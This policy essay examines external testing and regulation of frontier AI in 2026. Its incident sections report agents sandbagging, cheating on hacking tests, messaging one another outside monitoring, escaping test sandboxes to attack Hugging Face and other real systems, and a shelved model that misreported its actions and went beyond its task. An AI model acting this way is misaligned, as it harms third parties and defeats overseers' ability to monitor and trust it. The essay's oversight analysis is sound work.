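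Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would threaten tests of dangerous skills more directly, because it would make a model look less capable than it is. According to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026), OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model could sandbag unnoticed in adversarial tests. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so in ordinary tests. Its high scores in hacking and biology show that it did not hide those skills completely.

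Testers can use a tool like EvalDetectBench to find which tests models recognise most easily, then rewrite or drop them. They can also build more realistic tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the new model write another, though Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model in the conversation still affected the results. They can fine-tune a copy of the model to counter sandbagging. Testers also need evidence from more than one source, because METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October 2026, and UK AISI reported that December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

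### Harm before release

Outside testers usually see a model shortly before release, when it may already have been running inside the company for months. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was a research model, comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. During training runs in May and June, agents found unintended ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

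One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They let cyber evaluations resume after repairs. By 8 July, agents that were stuck on a hacking test had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. They pooled their discoveries, looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems and broke into Hugging Face's servers. A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the activity on 19 July, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

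The test's scores would have been a poor record of these events. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted it. The scores would have counted attacks that the agents had not carried out and left out the real attack.

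OpenAI ran these internal evaluations without the protections it gives its public products. It later found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test. An outside test of the public configuration could therefore have produced reassuring results while the internal configuration remained dangerous. OpenAI monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

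OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models in six of those runs had broken into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a much smaller review could easily have found nothing. The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

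Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm running the test environment, had left the connection open. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but continued the attack.
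- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was not, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model had already broken into one company's application when it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic blames the test environment more than the models' goals, and the false instructions make this explanation reasonable for much of what happened. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 mistook reality for a test, the opposite of the mistake testers usually worry about. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

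The same tester, Irregular, was involved in incidents at other companies. It was the contractor in the Muse Spark 1.1 break-in that Meta disclosed on 5 August, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May and stopped each time (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*). OpenAI also reported a case in Irregular's environment, separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in a post quoted by Simon Willison (2026).

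In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that unintended internet access led some models to attack real systems. When several developers rely on one specialist, a single mistake can affect all of them.

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access in the test that led to its incident. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by permitted means. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code an agent submitted to an open-source project, but the institute acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

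Testers switch off filters and provide powerful tools to measure a model's full abilities, so testing can be one of the most dangerous things done with a model. A check just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and rules that apply only once a model is released might never have covered the model responsible. To catch such problems, outsiders would need to see a company's controls when it first lets a new model run code or work near the internet.

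### Later versions and neglected dangers

A test result can become outdated even before the model is released. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the later version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Anyone relying on the earlier version's results would have underestimated the later one.

The hundredfold difference at OpenAI suggests that updating the instructions or software around a model can matter as much as training it further. Charnock and colleagues want testers to keep access to the version they examined after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the work. This would help settle disputes about old results, but someone would still have to test the new version.

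Tests also cover a narrow range of dangers. The main safety assessment in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* deals with chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, which are also the main subjects of government testing. It makes sense to give these priority because a failure could be catastrophic. But a model could pass every such test and still be unsafe when controlling a robot, as some models in *SayDo* were.

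Even in the areas testers cover best, old tests stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking ability in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has had to keep adding harder ones. Once models solve nearly everything on a test, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 with its better set-up, the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one or support a developer's claim that a model lacks the skill.

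Harder tests can also be unreliable. Some tasks in the test that OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on may have no known solution, in which case failing them reveals little about a model. OpenAI considers the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible one cause of the break-in. Testers need time to check that a new task is solvable and that a success is genuine, but they often get only a few days before a release, which is barely enough to run existing tests.

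### Flaws found and repaired

Outside testing has been most successful at finding specific weaknesses. Testers found the flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards, which OpenAI said it repaired before launch, and the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research also found that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all of its reinforcement learning runs, and the company now monitors every run involving its most capable models.

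Findings like these avoid most of the problems with failed tests. Testers who get past a filter have shown that it has a hole, however long they had to find it. Developers can then repeat the attack, change the filter and check whether the attack still works. They can be less certain that the change will stop a slightly different attack.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many flaws testers missed, or how many they reported that were never fixed. Developers and testers both have reasons to publicise their successes, so the documented cases may make outside oversight look more effective than it is. Still, at least one of these flaws was fixed before customers got the product, and the gap in monitoring at OpenAI might have lasted much longer without outsiders.

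### What a good test can establish

Suppose testers run one version of a model 300 times against a practice network, with the best tools they can build and 50 million tokens for each run, and it never gets in. They can say that this version did not break into this network with these tools and this token budget, and they can put an upper limit on its success rate under the same conditions. If its progress stopped long before the tokens ran out, more tokens would probably not have helped without better tools. If an earlier version succeeded more often under identical conditions, that is evidence that the new one is less able or less willing to do this task.

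If testers fail to get a model to break into a test network, they cannot conclude that the model is unable to hack. Someone with better tools might succeed against the same network, and another network might have a weakness that the model can find more easily. The evidence that the model lacks the ability is stronger if independent teams try different methods and all fail, especially if they also fine-tune a copy of the model and find no hidden skill.

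Claims about behaviour need more support. If a model never sabotages its work in 20,000 simulated tasks, testers can report a low rate of sabotage for those tasks. To claim the same for real use, they would also need evidence that the tasks resemble real ones and that the model acts no differently when it suspects a test. Such evidence is still weak for the newest models. Testing a finished model also cannot show what the model did inside the company before the testers had access to it, or how it will behave after the next update.

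## What happens when a test finds a problem

When testers get a new model to break into a practice network, the finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The developer usually hears first, because it supplied the model and reviews the draft report. Government testers may also tell other agencies. A warning can get lost even inside one company, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

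Outsiders can advise the developer privately about a finding, or publish it so that customers, journalists and legislators can react. A government can also fine the developer for breaking a legal duty, or order it to stop. Private evaluators, CAISI and UK AISI can only advise and publish, since none of them has any legal power over a release.

### Advice, publication and the developer's own decision

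Private advice works best when the developer can repair the problem, as OpenAI said it did with the flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards. It is much weaker when the only remedy is to hold back a model that has cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Publishing test findings could put pressure on developers, but it usually happens too late to influence the decision to launch. UK AISI's fuller account of GPT-6 Astra appeared 25 days after the model's release, and CAISI no longer publishes its reviews. Customers who read a report after launch can still stop using the model.

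When a test finds a problem, the company decides how to respond. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Models that reach the framework's "High" level of a dangerous capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach the "Critical" level also need them during development.

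A bad test result under this framework does not always prevent a model's release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model less than four weeks later, after concluding that Astra did reach the Critical level. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

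OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections the company had added, including stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI itself ran the tests, chose the protections and judged whether they were adequate, which they may well have been.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September it said it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

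Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name, but had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may be connected to the failures, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its limits. OpenAI had already blamed such persistence for part of the Hugging Face break-in.

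Jain explained the decision, but the press accounts do not say who made it. If OpenAI followed the process in its framework, its leadership made the decision, with oversight from its board. Rai, the Free Press Journal and NDTV Profit all credit internal testing, and none mentions an outside evaluator or a government official.

Outsiders may have influenced the decision indirectly. OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in and for another model's access to an Australian health database. The week before, it had paused training its top models on tasks involving external tools. Releasing a model known to go beyond its instructions would have been embarrassing then.

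The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a bad alignment result, which sceptics of self-regulation should acknowledge. It is much weaker evidence that outside oversight works, because OpenAI set the standard that the model failed and could have set a lower one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but unless it publishes the shelved model's scores, outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem was or how much the newer model improved.

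### When outsiders stopped or delayed a model

An outside finding led to a model being taken off the market in June 2026, but only after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

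Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government, which on 12 June ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, so it had to work out which report had prompted the order.

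The government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

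Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes the finding's importance. The company reports that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

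The order changed the product but may not have made anyone much safer. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker could have got the same help from other models throughout the 18 days. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and CAISI has not published its own. The episode also shows that a clean test before release can settle little, since the government had taken part in the testing and still acted three days after launch.

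Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a response. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker could do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else discover it?

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first question, based on Anthropic's evidence. A shared scale would help officials and companies use the same criteria when they argue about how serious a finding is, but companies that draft the scale have a reason to make serious findings look minor.

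Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the nearest thing to an outside veto before launch. Officials had previewed the model, and an unnamed source said they intervened because it had "Mythos-like" capability. That was a judgement about how powerful the model was, and officials did not publicly identify a test it had failed.

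Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, according to the same source. The review framework did not exist at the time, and companies were unsure which agency was in charge, CNN reported in a story carried by KEYT.

According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, OpenAI complied, whereas Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The government did not have to publish its evidence about GPT-5.6, so nobody else could judge whether the delay was justified.

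### What the fines punish

A company that refuses a voluntary test by CAISI or UK AISI breaks no law, so neither government can fine it. The laws that do carry fines impose them mostly for missing documents, false statements and broken promises. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the penalties in the three states. The EU's penalties are in Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act.

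| Law | Maximum fine | What it punishes | Power to withdraw a dangerous model | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, withholding or falsifying information, refusing the AI Office access to a model, ignoring measures the Commission has requested | Yes, within the EU | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
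| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send required documents, false statements about risk, unreported incidents, a large developer's breach of its own safety framework | None | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Breaking broadly similar duties | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Breaking similar duties, including the annual audit | None | 1 January 2027 for registration; 2028 for frameworks and audits |

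EU fines can be far larger than California's. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could face an EU fine of €1.5 billion. In California, a $1 million fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, which earns just over $500 million a year. For the leading developers, it would be tiny compared with the cost of a training run. The money alone would not deter a company that stood to earn billions from an early launch, though a state fine may also hurt its reputation, and fines for several violations would add up.

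None of the state laws bans a model from release for doing badly in a test. A test result can lead to a fine only if the company breaks its own promises. Suppose a large developer's published framework rules out releasing any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. If tests show that a model does this and the company releases it anyway, California can fine the company for breaking its framework. If the framework has no such rule, the company may be able to release the model legally as long as it describes the test results honestly.

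OpenAI would probably have been in this position with GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported failures concerned honesty and staying within a task, but the firm rules in OpenAI's framework depend on dangerous capabilities such as hacking. California would have had little basis for a fine if OpenAI had released the model and disclosed its assessments accurately.

The EU has stronger powers. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and a company that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its other duties. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores the request, so the request is close to an order. It would still need evidence to justify this, and a small staff would have to gather that evidence, often after the model's release in Europe.

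### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for binding powers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It starts from the usual 10^26 FLOP threshold and places the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, defined as those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years.

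Each very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The verifier would have access to the company's unredacted records, systems and staff, and would cover internal deployment as well as releases. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not delay bad news by negotiating over a draft.

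Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a company's monitoring of its internal agents is too weak. The company has until 15 March to say what it will do about the problem, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is enough. By 31 March the company must send the under secretary a summary of the findings with the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

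But if the company's plan is inadequate, the next step is unclear. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to it. It sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, though the under secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. Fathom, a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism is persuasive, because most of the flaws that testers have found so far were serious but far from emergencies.

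Verifiers would also apply an unusual standard, accepting safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A more useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk. In aviation, by contrast, the limit on catastrophic failures does not rise when an aircraft is more profitable. Weighing uncertain risks against the benefits a company hopes its product will bring may be no easier than setting a fixed limit for AI.

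Verifiers would lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had pointed out the fault and the company had ignored them. They would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. Few small evaluators could survive such a lawsuit, so some protection makes sense, but it leaves the risk of losing their licence as the main legal incentive for careful work.

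A verifier that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. As in California's law, "catastrophic" means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. "Imminent" means only "present or impending", which leaves the secretary considerable discretion.

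According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

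Under these rules, the government would have had to give Anthropic its reasons in June, because even a provisional order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The Amazon finding would probably not have justified such an order if weaker models could do the same thing. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not stop them from using export controls and citing a different security reason.

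In return, states could no longer impose their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue to enforce the federal requirements.

### Arguments for and against binding powers

The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a way to protect the public from catastrophe while giving companies one national standard instead of differing state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, favours having specialist verifiers assess the companies while the Commerce Department licenses the verifiers and intervenes only in an emergency. Congress would then not have to write technical standards that soon became obsolete. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases,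 provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

Many of the objections to such powers arose from the government's interventions in June. David Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models would undermine the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). American holds don't apply to Chinese developers' releases, and Axios cited two evaluations suggesting that Chinese models had already caught up in cybersecurity. If so, delaying an American model keeps it from defenders while attackers use a Chinese one. This is a good argument against long delays for ordinary hacking ability. It is a weaker argument against stopping a model that is about to cause a disaster itself, because the disaster would be just as harmful if the developer were American.

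The investor Paul Kedrosky expected government-controlled delays to reduce the value of AI companies. Others in the industry objected mainly to unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but complained of "a moving target". A statute with published criteria would address that complaint better than private requests from the White House. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, warned that companies might train their models to do well on whatever benchmarks a law relied on. The FRONTIER Act lets each verifier propose its own methods, which would make it harder to train for the tests but could also tempt companies to choose the least demanding verifier.

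### The Warner bill and the state of Congress

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create a safety board with 45 days' access to models, compared with a maximum of 30 days under the June order.

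On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did not vote on the bill, so the objection does not show how much support the bill had.

Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and had been negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Drafts of that bill would reportedly make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Those talks had also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the session between the November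 elections and the new Congress.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump dismissed the industry's own calls for a slowdown, so even a bill with sponsors from both parties is unlikely to pass. Both bills are still pending after the November elections, but their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

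## Why developers and governments keep to voluntary oversight or abandon it

Until Congress passes one of these bills, American developers can stop giving the government their models at any time, and the government can stop testing them. Most of the leading companies have kept participating so far, though some have cut back on what they promised. A rough comparison of the benefits and drawbacks explains much of this.

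### What a developer gains and loses

A company has a reason to take part as long as

c ≤ pF + r

where c is the cost of the delay, p is the chance that someone notices and punishes the company for leaving, and F is the penalty. The last term, r, is what the company gains by staying: trust among customers and recruits, government contracts, and perhaps a better defence in court if something goes wrong.

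A company with a yearly revenue of $70 billion, for example, might expect its next model to raise that by 5%, or $3.5 billion a year. A 30-day delay would cost it 30/365 of the increase, about $288 million. If leaving were certain to bring a $3 million fine, the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, the company would still save about $285 million by leaving, so r would have to be worth at least that much for the company to stay. Refusing a voluntary government test brings no fine, so r would then have to cover the whole cost of the delay.

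The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $2.1 billion for this company, and a 14% chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of the delay. But the EU fines companies for breaking legal duties, not for refusing to work with CAISI or UK AISI.

American officials can also hurt a company in ways that testing laws don't cover. Their June order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 18 days. If the illustrative company lost a tenth of its revenue for that long, it would lose about $345 million, more than it would lose from the delay. Nobody has shown that refusing a test would bring such an order, but a company may agree to testing to avoid the risk.

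In practice c is often much smaller than $290 million, because testers can work while the company finishes its own checks. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra probably delayed nothing. This helps explain why developers accept short tests so readily. It also means that an arrangement can survive because its tests are too short to cost much, so the public should take little reassurance from its survival.

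Whether a company waits also depends on its rivals. If a competitor releases a similar model during the 30 days and takes away 1% of the company's revenue for a year, c rises by $700 million to about $990 million. With r at $500 million, the company will wait if its rivals wait and refuse if they don't. Either practice could last once established, and one large developer's departure could lead the others to follow.

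Nobody has measured r, so anyone could explain a company's decision afterwards by choosing a convenient value. The formula is more useful for predicting how companies' behavior will change. It implies that they will become less willing to hold back when they expect rivals to continue, and that they will prefer rules that apply to everyone over promises that bind only themselves.

Recruitment is the part of r that developers have described best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects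 that a company that leads in order to influence its rivals also gives them a reason to go faster.

The legal benefit of outside testing is harder to judge. A record of testing might help a company show that it had been careful, but candour about risk can also become evidence against it. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) over the danger of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders on how severe the threats are.

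### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. No company could put some of the strongest safeguards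 in place alone, and Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers it currently impossible to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

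The promise had included an escape clause since the first version of the policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it, so that Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced it into very expensive measures or a pause.

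Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a published risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It would still delay a "highly capable" model if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors had strong protections that it had yet to match. A highly capable model is one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. These conditions don't cover the most likely situation, in which several close rivals have weaker protections. Anthropic has said it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it has not promised to.

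Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they thought an honest account of what the company would do was better than a promise it would probably break. This is a fair defence of the decision, but in making it they also concede that the industry's strongest voluntary promise was unlikely to survive the conditions it was written for.

A much harsher judgement came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, the signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three charges:

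- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage.
- It dropped its commitment to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The company's own filing for the share sale supports the first charge. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next. The second charge is accurate, except that the signatories say Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", when the company announced the change and explained it at length. The third concerns bills in California and New York. Anthropic counts the resulting laws among its policy's successes, but it could still have tried to soften the bills first.

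The statement had no obvious effect on investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the share sale, the largest ever. The Center for AI Safety thinks that other safety organisations criticise Anthropic too little because they depend on money from its leaders. If so, the people best placed to notice a broken promise have a reason not to report it, which lowers p.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. That added tens of billions of dollars to its market value, far more than the illustrative delay costs. One morning's share price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else, but it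 does not suggest that caution always lowers a developer's share price.

Anthropic has cut back on outside testing too. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI after Mythos 5 acted against real targets in the institute's tests. A company that gives testers a powerful model with its filters off may share the blame for what the model does, so the formula has to include this risk as well as delay.

### Where cooperation has grown

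Over the same period, more companies accepted government testing, including Meta, which reportedly agreed to the White House framework in August. Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed with CAISI before the June order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot explain their decision. They more likely signed for government contracts and goodwill, and because agreements with no published minimum testing period are easy to comply with.

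Some developers have also supported binding state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The Illinois bill passed by a large majority and requires an annual audit, which advocates had failed to get into the other two laws.

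This support costs a large developer little. A fairly deep audit might cost around $1 million, while the delay in the example would cost $290 million, and the law makes rivals pay for audits too. Companies have been slower to support duties that would delay the release of a profitable model.

The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 were therefore more surprising. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the heads of the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Besides Amodei, they were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

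The idea had been gaining support all summer. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) lists an appeal from Anthropic in June, similar remarks by Altman in July, and a petition by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. Amodei also signed the petition. On 9 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

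According to Sharma (2026) in *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own. The Hugging Face break-in helped to change his mind. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached what he called critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. He did not propose that companies stop training.

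A company should lose less by waiting if its rivals agree to wait too, but it was unclear what limits these four would accept. Altman committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators. Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models before release, and Hassabis favoured an industry standards body. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* raises the possibility that competition authorities might not allow companies to coordinate their pace. An agreement between competitors to release products more slowly can look much like a cartel, even when its purpose is safety. None of the companies wants to slow down alone, so they may need the government's permission to coordinate.

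President Trump dismissed the calls two days later and described the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN. The accord he and six companies signed at the end of the month dealt with internal controls and auditors.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a more concrete step. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic kept releasing updated models during the autumn, so the slowdown affected the next generation but not the products it was already selling.

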